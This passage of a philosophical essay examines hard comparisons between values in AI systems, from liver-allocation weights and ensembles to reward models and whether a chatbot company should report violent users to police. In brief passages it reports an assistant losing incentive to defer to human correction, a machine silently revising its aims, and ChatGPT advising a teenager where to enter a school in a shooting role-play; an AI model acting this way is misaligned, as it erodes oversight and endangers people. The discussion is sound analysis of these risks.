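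Wang's own answer concerns what people want from systems that act for them. Suppose all experts on transplant ethics have the relevant information and agree, with certainty, that several values of λ are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. A system with one fixed λ would still not match their view, because it would treat a case they all consider open as settled. Wang adds that people might distrust such a system, as they would distrust a person who found every painful dilemma easy.

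### Easy choices among trade-offs

Engineers can avoid choosing weights by looking for the Pareto set. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The Pareto set contains every option that no other option dominates, so improving on any of them in one respect means making it worse in another. Here are four liver policies with invented results.

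| Policy | Deaths a year | Average journey in nautical miles | In the Pareto set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 200 | Yes |
| Q | 1,700 | 199 | Yes |
| R | 1,450 | 320 | Yes |
| S | 1,520 | 210 | No, because P is better in both respects |

P and R might be hard to compare, since R prevents 50 deaths but makes every journey much longer. P and Q are both in the Pareto set because Q does slightly better on distance, but they are easy to compare, since P prevents 200 deaths in exchange for one extra nautical mile. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are also both in the Pareto set.

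The Pareto set doesn't distinguish hard comparisons from ties either. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Both bundles are in the set, and they would also be in it if she found them impossible to rank. To tell which is true, we need to know how she compares fruit, and we can't learn that from the quantities.

Goodman's main example is software that recommends job applicants and has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions usually can't all be met at once. Goodman concludes that certain conceptions of fairness are on a par. But the proof doesn't rule out that one of the conditions matters far more for hiring, as preventing 200 deaths matters more than a nautical mile. Goodman also relies on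 the claim that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, which has no single correct definition. That supports his conclusion better, but it doesn't show that any two definitions are comparable in a fourth way.

An apparent trade-off may also disappear once the facts are better known. *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation* models how patients' decisions to accept an organ change when the allocation rules change. In this model, the acuity circles policy leads to more refused offers and less benefit from transplants than the policy it replaced, while geographic equity stays about the same. If that is right, the newer policy reduces the benefit from transplants for very little gain in equity, and a policymaker who saw a hard comparison between efficiency and equity was mistaken about what the policy would achieve.

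### Doubt, equality and a 50 per cent probability

Some AI systems produce probabilities rather than a fixed answer, so one might hope to recognise a hard comparison from how evenly the probabilities are spread. Engineers measure this with entropy. For two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

If a system gives each of two patients a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1, the highest possible value. If it gives one patient 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47.

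Wang objects that entropy can be high for different reasons. A system might give two patients equal probabilities, and so an entropy of 1, because it has no information on whether the liver would survive the flight, because the patients have the same MELD score and live in the same town, or because the comparison really is hard, as with the electrician and the librarian.

This objection is right about a single measurement, but engineers can take more than one. They could supply the missing information about the liver. If the entropy then falls sharply, ignorance of that fact was keeping it high. They could also give one of the two matching patients an extra MELD point. If the patients were equal and the system is sensitive to one point, the probabilities should move strongly towards that patient. If the entropy stays high after both changes, ordinary ignorance and exact equality become less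 likely explanations. One could still object that the system lacks knowledge of the correct weights, and no further fact about the liver would show whether that is true.

### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang suggests another approach, based on a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Like Rabinowicz's earlier account of parity, the model starts from the permissible rankings, which Hájek and Rabinowicz compare to the members of a jury. In an AI system, the jury could be an ensemble, a group of machine-learning models whose outputs engineers combine, usually by voting. In Wang's version, each model uses slightly different weights, and the system reaches a verdict only if all the models agree.

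Suppose officials score two liver allocation policies out of ten on lives saved and on equality of patients' access. Policy A scores 8 for lives and 3 for access, and policy B scores 4 and 8. The three models use a weight of 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60 for lives and the remainder for access. At a weight of 0.50, A's total is 0.50 × 8 + 0.50 × 3 = 5.5, and B's is 6. The table shows the results when A's access score rises and everything else stays the same.

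| A's access score | Weight on lives 0.50 | Weight on lives 0.55 | Weight on lives 0.60 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A 5.50, B 6.00 | A 5.75, B 5.80 | A 6.00, B 5.60 | None |
| 3.1 | A 5.55, B 6.00 | A 5.795, B 5.80 | A 6.04, B 5.60 | None |
| 4.5 | A 6.25, B 6.00 | A 6.425, B 5.80 | A 6.60, B 5.60 | A |

The models rank A and B differently in the first row, and still do after the small improvement in the second. A and B therefore fit the pattern expected of a hard comparison under the small-improvement test. A large enough improvement brings the models into agreement, as in the last row. A single score with a weight of 0.55 would have put B ahead in the first two rows, by 0.05 and 0.005, without showing officials that a slightly different weight would reverse the result.

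The model with a weight of 0.55 makes no difference to these verdicts. A's lead over B changes linearly with the weight, so if A scores higher than B at both the highest and lowest weights, it also does at every weight in between. With two objectives and scores of this form, officials need only decide on the two ends of the range. Policies that differ in lives or access can't tie in every model, because two models with different weights can both score A and B as equal only if the policies match on both lives and access. This fits the view that unlike burdens are almost never exactly equal, but it follows from the ensemble's design, so it isn't evidence for that view.

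Wang doesn't claim to have tested the idea, and expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single score. Transplant teams could hardly use one to allocate each liver, since they would often get no verdict while the organ deteriorated. Officials would do better to use the ensemble to choose a rule, then let the rule rank patients. Contractualists would also apply it at that level, since each value of λ gives a different principle.

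### Who sets the range, and where it ends

The verdict depends on which weights the ensemble includes. If a fourth official adds 0.45 as an acceptable weight on lives, the new model scores A at 6.075 and B at 6.2 in the last row of the table. The ensemble then no longer returns a verdict for A, even though the policies are the same and there is no new evidence about livers. If all the weights had been 0.60 or above, A would have won unanimously from the start.

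In its *Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines*, OPTN invited the public to take part in a "values prioritization exercise" to help a committee rank the factors in a new allocation score. Cafarella and McDermott's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (2023) reported on the exercise alongside a mathematical analysis of possible rules. The exercise used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people typically compare factors two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, and analysts convert the answers into weights.

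Officials could derive an average weight or a range from answers like these, but they can't simply adopt the range. If they admit every weight that anyone proposes, including those from people who misunderstood the question or want to protect their own hospital, the ensemble will almost never be unanimous. If they exclude the most extreme tenth of answers, they need a reason to exclude a tenth rather than a fifth. Wang's imagined experts agree on which weights are permissible, unlike a crowd in which each person thinks their own weight is the only correct one.

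Experts could set the range instead. *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and Cohen, 2022) proposes a framework for organ allocation that combines ethical theory, modelling and the views of the people affected. A contractualist would add that each weight needs a justification that both the librarian and the electrician could accept. If a weight of 0.45 gives too little importance to the risk of death, a patient who is likely to die as a result can reasonably reject a rule that uses that weight. On this view, officials have to compare the patients' complaints before they can build the ensemble. The system can then apply their judgment consistently to thousands of policies, including combinations that nobody had considered.

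The verdict also changes abruptly at the ends of the range. With the original three models, there is no verdict when A's access score is 3.99, but all three rank A first when it is 4.01. Nobody believes that 0.50 is a permissible weight while 0.499 is not. The change is abrupt because the computer requires exact numbers for the ends of the range. Officials could mark weights from 0.45 to 0.50 as borderline, but they would then have to say exactly where the borderline cases begin.

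*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin 2025) uses a different method but faces a similar difficulty. Lin would allocate livers to produce the greatest expected benefit after transplant, with two limits. Doctors must be sufficiently confident in a predicted difference between patients before acting on it, and they may not pass over someone at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. A patient just below the high-risk threshold lacks the protection given to a slightly sicker patient. Lin tested how different thresholds changed the results, and officials could do the same with an ensemble. If A's access score is 4.5, the verdict depends on leaving out the weight of 0.45. If it is 5, A wins with or without that weight, so officials can be more confident that the verdict doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit on the weights.

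An ensemble also can't show why its models have different weights. Engineers use a related technique, robust optimisation, when they believe there is one correct set of weights but don't know what it is. Wang stresses that the proposed ensemble is instead based on the assumption that no single set is correct. Yet an engineer who is unsure which weight is correct could build the same three models as one who considers all three weights permissible, and the models would disagree in the same way. In the terms used for the postman's case, the disagreement may come from ignorance, vagueness or a gap, and the people who chose the weights have to say which.

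American officials have not settled on a range for livers. OPTN (2025) recorded in July that the federal agency overseeing it had told it to pause, but not cancel, work on continuous distribution. In January, OPTN (2026) voted 11 to 0 to approve development of a new project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation".

### What forced choices leave out

Developers of language models rarely write down weights for values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the model produces two answers to the same request and a person says which is better. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The person must pick one of the two answers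 and has no way to say that she can't compare them.

Suppose people find answers A and B hard to compare and choose each half the time. They prefer A+, a slightly better version of A, to A 95 per cent of the time, but still choose evenly between A+ and B. A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score and predicts choices from the scores, using the same formula as the Dutch lockdown survey. If developers collect the same number of choices for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

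| Comparison | What people chose | What the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ in 95 per cent | A+ in 79 per cent |
| A+ or B | A+ in 50 per cent | A+ in 66 per cent |
| B or A | B in 50 per cent | B in 66 per cent |

The reward model now ranks A+ above B and B above A, although people favoured neither option in either comparison. No three scores can match all the choices, because if A and B scored equally, A+ would score above both. A language model trained on these scores would learn to choose A+ over B, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that this came from fitting a complete ranking to choices that didn't form one.

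Wang thinks the problem begins even earlier, because the same recorded choice can come about in different ways. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and then formed a preference by thinking about it. Wang thinks training a model on a written list of principles, as in Constitutional AI, doesn't solve this, because developers still use a single reward to settle trade-offs between the principles.

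Benavoli and colleagues identify a further danger, building on a model of an assistant that can act at once or let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found that the assistant in that model has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and treats her as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues set out to prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to the assistant, since she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. If so, she might lose some control over the assistant because she had no way to tell it that she couldn't compare the options. They recommend dropping the assumption that human preferences are complete.

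Wang doubts that ordinary people could reliably use an added "incomparable" button, because it takes careful thought to distinguish a hard comparison from uncertainty or indifference, and experts who could do so would not represent the public. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment with gambles gives some reason to be more hopeful, since ordinary participants seem to have distinguished hard comparisons from ties. It is less clear whether they could distinguish hard comparisons from uncertainty about their own tastes, so Wang's doubt still applies to that distinction.

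### Testing language models

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) examines the discretion that people and language models exercise when the principles for judging answers disagree about which of two answers is better. Wang objects that conflicts between principles are just trade-offs of the kind found in a Pareto set. A principle of saving lives and a principle of shortening journeys disagree about policies P and Q, but it isn't hard to weigh 200 deaths against one nautical mile. Counting such conflicts can show how often a model has to set a principle aside, but not how often it faces a hard comparison.

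Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied completeness more directly in *Utility Engineering*, also from 2025. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, presenting each pair in both orders. They fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value and random variation around it. More capable models chose more decisively, which the researchers interpreted as a form of completeness. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The estimated rate of cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

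That figure is some evidence against widespread random picking. A model that chose at random between the outcomes in a group of three would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a rate of 1 per cent means it can be choosing at random in at most about 4 per cent of groups. But a model may choose consistently between outcomes that are hard to compare, perhaps because its training rewarded one kind of answer. Its choices would then look complete, like those of an official who always gives the liver to the nearer patient because she has to give it to someone.

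When a model chose each outcome about half the time, the experimenters couldn't tell from that alone whether it was indifferent or found the comparison hard. Wang goes further and says that choices alone can never clearly separate hard comparisons from equality or uncertainty. On Wang's reading, no existing study shows that language models can identify options as incommensurable.

We can check how much of this objection is right by applying the small-improvement test to choices. Suppose we ask a model many times to choose between liver policies A and B, between A+ and B, and between A+ and A. It picks each policy half the time in the first two comparisons and picks A+ over A 95 per cent of the time. These are the same proportions that the reward model couldn't match. If A and B were equal and the model's errors were the same size in every comparison, it should also have picked A+ over B about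 95 per cent of the time. Its choices are therefore evidence against a tie between A and B.

The kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted could partly explain these results by giving B a large random variation. If A and A+ each vary by 1 unit, B varies by 10, and B's average lies midway between theirs, the formula predicts that A+ will beat A 95 per cent of the time but beat B only 55 per cent of the time. The comparison with B would then seem hard only because B's value is noisy. An experimenter can test this explanation by improving B as well. If B's value is that noisy, B+ can beat B 95 per cent of the time only by being so much better that it also beats A nearly every time. If B+ still beats A only half the time, noise of this kind doesn't explain the pattern.

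Wang is still right that uncertainty could explain these answers. A model could give exactly them if it used a different weight on lives each time, drawn from the range between 0.50 and 0.60. It would choose A+ over A at every weight, but its choice between A+ and B would depend on the weight drawn. This pattern is consistent with uncertainty about the correct weight, with several permissible weights, or with a change of mind. If half the people in a crowd always favour lives and the other half always favour access, their combined choices will also match those of one person who finds the choice hard, though nobody in the crowd does. Experimenters can at least rule out the crowd by testing each person separately.

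Asking the model directly might help. Wang accepts that advanced language models can call a choice hard and explain which option is better in which respect, but thinks they are playing the role of someone making the decision and aren't weighing objectives of their own. Either way, experimenters can compare what a model writes with what it chooses. If it describes the comparison between A and B as hard but always picks A+, a trivially improved version of A, over B, its description doesn't match its choices. If it also calls the comparison between P and Q hard, it is probably labelling every trade-off as hard. A model that passed both tests would label as hard much the same cases that people do, but we still wouldn't know whether there was a correct weight that neither people nor the model had found.

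## A chatbot user who writes of hurting someone: tie, gap or call for judgment

Someone who types angry thoughts into a chatbot probably doesn't expect anyone to weigh their interests against a stranger's safety, whereas patients on a waiting list know that officials will compare them with other people. Suppose a waiter spends three evenings telling a chatbot that he would like to hurt his former manager. The company's software flags the conversation, and the human reviewers put the chance that he will attack her at 1 in 200. They can tell the police or keep quiet.

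Report is the principle that companies must tell the police about such conversations, and Silence is the principle that they must not. The waiter objects to Report because the police would read what he has told nobody else, and might turn up at his door even though he would never have touched her. The manager objects to Silence because a warning might protect her from serious injury. Her complaint would plainly be stronger if the chance of an attack were 1 in 2, and his would plainly be stronger if it were 1 in a million. Suppose neither complaint seems stronger when the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. These figures are invented, and real reviewers could not estimate the risk so exactly.

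### What OpenAI tells its users

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published its own answer several times. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company wrote that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer users who might harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described people as incensed that the company was scanning conversations and passing some to the police.

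A contractualist can explain why self-harm might call for a different rule. An adult who may hurt himself has both complaints, since he would lose privacy if the company called the police and protection if it didn't. The comparison therefore falls within one life, and his own view of it carries special weight. The waiter has no such authority over how much protection his manager should give up. The argument is weaker for a person in a crisis, who may later wish someone had stepped in.

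Three weeks after the August post, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that some of the company's principles conflict. He thinks conversations with AI deserve the protection that society gives to what people tell their doctors and lawyers, with exceptions for threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers on the scale of a massive cyberattack. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. If a user under 18 is thinking of suicide, OpenAI will try to contact the parents, and if it can't reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities. To find out who is under 18, it may ask some adults for identification, a loss of privacy that Altman considers worthwhile.

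OpenAI doesn't give teenagers' safety strict priority over their privacy. Such a priority would make every comparison easy, since any gain in safety would outweigh any loss of privacy. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents can't read their teenager's conversations, and when the company alerts them to signs of acute distress, it shares only what they need to know. So even for teenagers, it judges some gains in safety too small to justify the loss of privacy.

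The rule about harm to others came under scrutiny after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people on 10 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had closed the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025. It had not told the police, because its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required before contacting them. About a dozen employees had discussed the user's messages, and some had urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal.

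O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent danger without discussing a target, a means or a time. The company would refer the same account under the new criteria. Global News, which had received no answer to similar questions, asked exactly when the change had taken effect. OpenAI had also made its wording firmer by April, writing that "we notify law enforcement" where conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

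The number of referrals seems to have risen steeply. OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that pace, the yearly total would be 27 to 53 times what it was before. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the rise comes from the new criteria rather than from more users or better detection.

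### One decision, two outcomes

Mint also describes a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his school for hours at a time, and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to tell the police about him either. As far as employees knew when the story appeared, he had not hurt anyone.

Reviewers have to apply a principle before anyone knows how a case will turn out, so the different outcomes in Canada and Texas don't show that silence was wrong in one case and right in the other. If two conversations contain the same evidence of danger, the same principle covers both, and the people at risk have equally strong complaints against silence, whatever happens later. Outcomes are still evidence of how well the reviewers judge risk. If users they judged harmless keep attacking people, the reviewers are underestimating the risk, and possible victims have a stronger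 complaint than the company thought.

Mint reports that OpenAI's investigators wanted many more referrals, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. The company also gave the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families as a reason for restraint. This burden differs from lost privacy, since a user might not mind a trained reviewer reading his messages but might mind very much if officers questioned him in front of his children. Fear of such a visit could also stop angry people from writing to a chatbot. That might remove a harmless way of calming down, or it might keep some from rehearsing an attack, and it is unclear from the reports which happens more often.

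### Tossing a coin

If the waiter's complaint and the manager's were exactly equal, neither person could demand to win. Tossing a coin would give them the same chance, and the result would not depend on whether the reviewer sympathised more with an angry employee or a frightened manager. The loser could not say that the company had taken his or her interests less seriously. Wang adds that choosing at random is fast and takes few resources.

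The small-improvement test undermines this argument. If the complaints were tied, another angry message that raised the reviewers' estimate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 199 would break the tie, and the company should report him without tossing a coin. But the comparison seems as hard as before.

A defender of lotteries could make the weaker claim that each person should have some chance of winning, because each has a serious complaint that the other's doesn't defeat. But it is hard to say how large that chance should be. With even odds across the whole hard range, the company would never report users whose risk is just below 1 in 1,000, but would report half of those just above it.

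To avoid the jump, the company could let the chance of a report rise gradually, from zero at a risk of 1 in 1,000 to certainty at 1 in 50. If the chance rises in proportion to the risk, the waiter has a 21 per cent chance of being reported. If it rises by the same amount each time the risk doubles, he has a 54 per cent chance. Nothing in the case favours either schedule. Each also sets an exact risk at which the chance of a report is even, about 1 in 95 on the first schedule and 1 in 224 on the second. The company would be treating the complaints as tied at that point, although the lottery was meant for cases in which there is no tie.

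A separate toss for each conversation also destroys the assurance that a principle should give. The waiter could rely on privacy under Silence, and the manager could rely on a warning under Report, but a coin toss would assure neither of them of anything. Repeated reviews would raise the waiter's risk of being reported. If the company tossed a coin every time its software flagged him, it would have a 97 per cent chance of reporting him at least once in five flags. To keep the odds even, it would have to toss once per user and reuse the result.

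The company could instead toss a coin once to choose between Report and Silence, then publish the outcome so that people could plan around it. But that one toss would decide the policy for hundreds of millions of users and everyone they might write about. The people in Reuter and Messerli's survey were less willing to toss a coin over the more important choices in their own lives.

After an attack, the victim's family would want to know why nobody had warned her. Wang observes that randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. A company can't escape accountability this way, since somebody decided to use the coin and chose the odds. But if the family asked why the company had kept quiet about this particular man, it couldn't give them a reason.

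### Returning no verdict

A system that treats the comparison as a gap could return no verdict, as an ensemble does when its models disagree. But the police won't hear about the waiter unless someone tells them, so returning no verdict has the same effect as Silence. It would have the same effect as Report if the software sent every flagged conversation to the police unless it reached a verdict against reporting. The company would have to defend either default on its own merits, as a legislature would have to defend the margin it chose for its drug law.

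The company could try to compromise by closing the waiter's account. He would keep his secrets but lose a tool that he might use to plan an attack. However, the manager would get no warning, and the company could no longer see what he wrote. If he opened another account, the closure would hardly inconvenience him or make the manager safer. According to O'Leary's letter, the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge shooting had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public.

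Leaving a choice open can also end badly for both people. Suppose the reviewers look at the waiter's conversation on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. He keeps writing, but nothing he adds makes an attack seem more or less likely. A later report would give the police more of his private messages and less time to act. The last column shows the chance that the police would prevent an attack if he were going to carry one out.

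| Option | Messages the police would read | Chance of preventing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Monday | 60 | 80 per cent |
| Report on Wednesday | 90 | 60 per cent |
| Report on Friday | 120 | 40 per cent |
| Never report | 0 | 0 per cent |

Suppose reporting the waiter on Monday, Wednesday or Friday is hard to compare with never reporting him. On Monday the reviewers may do either, and they wait. They wait again on Wednesday, then report him on Friday. Each choice looks permissible by itself, yet reporting him on Friday is worse for both the waiter and the manager than reporting him on Monday. If the reviewers tossed a coin on each of these days until they reported him, there would be a 3 in 8 chance that they reported him on Wednesday or Friday, when a Monday report would have been better for both.

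The reviewers could avoid this by choosing between whole plans on Monday. Reporting on Wednesday or Friday is worse for both people than reporting at once, so the only plans left are to report at once or never. But if they choose never, they have to keep to it on Friday, when a report could still give the manager a 40 per cent chance of protection. A legislature that has given up a good law can usually bring it back, so it makes sense to tell it not to settle for a worse one, but the reviewers can't go back to Monday. It would be a poor answer to tell the manager that she must go unwarned because they once had a better opportunity to warn her.

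Waiting makes sense if the reviewers lack evidence, because the user's next messages may show what he intends. If they already know as much as they are likely to learn, and are struggling to compare privacy with safety, waiting makes a report worse without making the comparison easier. Anyone building a system that waits in hard cases first needs to know whether those cases will be hard because evidence is missing or because the considerations are difficult to compare.

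### Judging which reason is sufficient

Scanlon would ask whether the waiter has sufficient reason to reject Report, given what the manager has at stake. The reviewers are trying to find out whether the waiter's reason is sufficient, and they may get it wrong, because declaring it sufficient doesn't make it so.

They can make some progress by comparing different versions of the rule, without settling how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth. Suppose a company reported only users who had stated a target, a means and a time. Possible victims could reject this version, because someone may be about to attack without having typed all three, and a careful attacker could easily leave one out. If the company instead reported everyone who wrote a violent sentence, users could reject that version, because people also write about violence in novels, in history essays and in moments of rage that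 soon pass.

A rule like the one OpenAI now describes falls between these. Under it, trained people read a flagged conversation in context, and the company tells the police if the risk seems imminent and credible. This is what Scanlon calls a schematic principle, because reviewers must judge whether the danger in a particular case is a sufficient reason to break a confidence. The drawback of this flexibility is that users can no longer tell exactly which words would lead the company to contact the police.

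OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. They can improve the estimate of the danger, and perhaps explain that men who write things like this waiter's messages seldom attack anyone. But once everyone agrees that the risk is 1 in 200, the reviewers still have to judge whether that is enough reason to expose him, and a psychiatrist has no special knowledge of that question.

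Sometimes another option makes the judgment unnecessary. In April, OpenAI planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. If the waiter had named his sister and she could calm him down, the company might protect the manager without calling the police. The waiter would also have a weaker complaint about privacy, because he had agreed to the arrangement. But if his sister ignored the message or took his side, the reviewers would still have to decide whether to call the police.

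### Committing to one side

On Ruth Chang's view, by contrast, if the two complaints are on a par, the reviewers can't discover that only one of them is sufficient, however long they think. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a talk Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025, in which Chang said that people facing a hard choice either commit or drift. If Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par for a woman and she commits herself to Harry, she makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. If she drifts into a relationship with Harry, she still chooses him intentionally, but he remains on a par with the other two.

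Chang's proposal for AI, the Parity Framework, leaves this kind of choice to people. A machine usually concludes that one option is better or that the two are equal. Chang would add another possible result, that the choice is hard. When a machine reaches that result, it "should halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes her. A person then commits to one side. According to Cheng's summary, even if the machine correctly predicts which side she would take, its values and hers will diverge unless she actually takes it.

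In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares a machine that forces a ranking to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Their choices may all be good, but the child never decides what sort of person to become. This is a strong reason for leaving hard choices about a person's own life to that person. It supports human control over the waiter's case less directly, because the waiter and the manager will have to live with somebody else's choice whichever reviewer commits.

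OpenAI already has people review conversations that its software flags as possibly dangerous, mainly to catch intent and nuance that automated systems can miss. A conversation containing a detailed plan to kill someone tomorrow would go to a reviewer even though it is an easy case. Chang's machine would instead pass on a conversation because privacy and safety were hard to compare, even if everybody agreed about the facts, so that people could settle what the facts leave open.

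Suppose a company reads a conversation and does not report it, then a year later adopts a rule under which it would. If Scanlon is right and the people at risk had sufficient reason to reject the earlier rule, the company made a mistake and wronged anyone who went unwarned. If the complaints were on a par, the earlier rule was permissible, and the company committed itself to safety by adopting the new one, so it owes possible victims more from then on. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account fits either reading. Altman's apology for not alerting the police, which Mint reports, fits the first more naturally, though people also apologise for harm they could not have been expected to prevent.

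The two readings also affect how the reviewers should treat disagreement. If an answer already exists, a colleague who disagrees is evidence that they may have missed something, and they should discuss the case further. If the reasons don't settle the case, a colleague who prefers privacy need not have missed anything, and more discussion won't help. The company then needs someone with the authority to commit to one option on its behalf, so that what happens to the waiter doesn't depend on who is on duty.

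### Who has the authority to commit?

A commitment of this kind uses what philosophers call a normative power, the power to create a reason that did not exist before. People use such powers when they make a promise or sign a contract. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that robots lack them. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but it has no will or personal autonomy that others should respect, so its choice creates no new reason. The argument applies equally to a chatbot. If it reported the waiter after finding the comparison hard, its report would not give anybody a reason to report the next user.

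The chatbot's designers could commit in advance by programming it to always choose safety in cases like this user's. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that the system would then no longer treat the choice as hard, because one option would rank higher. The designers may also lack the right kind of authority. Nobody can make a decision in advance if it belongs to a meeting, and a programmer who rigs a voting machine exercises power, but not the voters' power to decide.

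Their other objection is that a commitment creates new hard cases. Suppose the company decides to report users in cases like the waiter's. Then the software flags a nurse who poses the same danger but has also told the chatbot about her abortion and her father's drinking. Her complaint about privacy is stronger than his, and the reviewers may be unable to say whether the company's commitment to safety outweighs it. The commitment is still useful because it makes the waiter's case and many like it easy, but no list of commitments will settle every case beforehand.

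Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that engineers could easily teach a machine to find hard cases. Scoring each conversation separately can't represent parity, so the training data would have to describe pairs of conversations, and 1,000 conversations make 499,500 pairs. Small differences in wording also don't match small differences in danger. The same threat can be harmless in a draft crime novel and alarming in a message about a real person. In Cheng's summary, Chang criticises designers who use measurable stand-ins for what they value, such as judging job applicants by how closely their CVs resemble those of existing staff. A count of violent words would be a similarly poor stand-in for danger.

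If neither the machine nor its designers can commit, its user might. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine a delivery robot that stops and phones its user for a decision. A chatbot that did the same would ask the waiter whether to report him. The manager could reject any arrangement that let the waiter decide, and the waiter could likewise reject one that let her decide.

That leaves the company, but a promise binds the person who makes it, and it is not obvious that a company can commit on behalf of two other people. The waiter may have accepted the company's terms when he opened his account, which gives it some authority over what happens to his messages, but the manager may never have used a chatbot. A legislature has a better claim to decide for both, because both could have a say through their representatives, while the manager has no say in a company's internal policy. A law still would not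 prove that one complaint was stronger than the other. After the shooting, the Canadian government threatened a new law, and experts urged caution, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

### When there is no time to ask

Wang agrees with Chang that some choices are hard but doubts that machines should always stop and ask. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its own purpose and endanger people. The same may hold in financial trading, war and parts of healthcare. Wang also complains that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means.

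For a chatbot, the answer depends on which decision it faces. The decision to call the police about the waiter can usually wait a few hours for a reviewer. More than 200 referrals in a quarter is only two or three a day, though reviewers must read many more conversations than they refer. But the chatbot must also reply to his next message within seconds, and reviewers could not approve every reply to every angry user in that time. It may refuse to go on, change the subject, or keep talking in the hope of calming him. In the Texas case, according to Mint, ChatGPT played along with the role-play and advised the teenager where to enter the building.

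Companies therefore have to settle many such replies in advance. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will limit the practical information about weapons that ChatGPT gives to users under 18. Rijo notes that the limit applies even without any sign of violent intent, and that OpenAI can also end chats that show a fixation on violence. This comparison is easier than the one about the police, because a curious teenager who can't get instructions loses a little freedom, but nobody reads his messages or sends police to his home.

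When a machine can neither wait nor rely on a rule, Wang sees two remaining possibilities. One is to pick arbitrarily, which Wang accepts for a choice like a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona but not for every hard choice. On Wang's reading, Chang objects to arbitrary picking even for the holiday, because the options are on a par rather than equal. Both would presumably object to arbitrary picking in the waiter's case, where so much is at stake for two people.

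Or the machine could resolve the choice itself. Wang means that it would form a preference where it had none by thinking the matter through, without learning any new facts, much as a person sometimes changes her priorities. Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine do this as people can. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes.

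Wang lists reasons to hesitate even if this became possible. A machine that can revise its aims may come to pursue ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. People may also want to make some decisions about competing values themselves. Suppose that, over thousands of conversations like the waiter's, a chatbot gradually gave more importance to safety and less to privacy. Users would then be subject to a new rule that nobody had adopted or announced. They could not have objected to it beforehand, and the reviewers might notice it only when the number of reports began to rise.

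Wang thinks there might be one reason to let machines resolve such choices. If we come to hold an AI system accountable for what it does, we can do so in hard cases only if it resolves them rather than merely picking an option. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem to doubt that machines can be accountable at all. A contractualist has a further reason to prefer human decisions for now, because the waiter and the manager are each owed a justification from someone who can answer their objections and change the rule if the objections are good.

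### Comparing the treatments

| Treatment | What happens to the waiter's conversation | What he and the manager can rely on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie: toss a coin | The police receive it half the time | Nothing beyond the odds | Small changes in the risk should settle the matter, but don't |
| Gap: return no verdict | The default applies | The default, if they know it | The default decides, and delay can harm both people |
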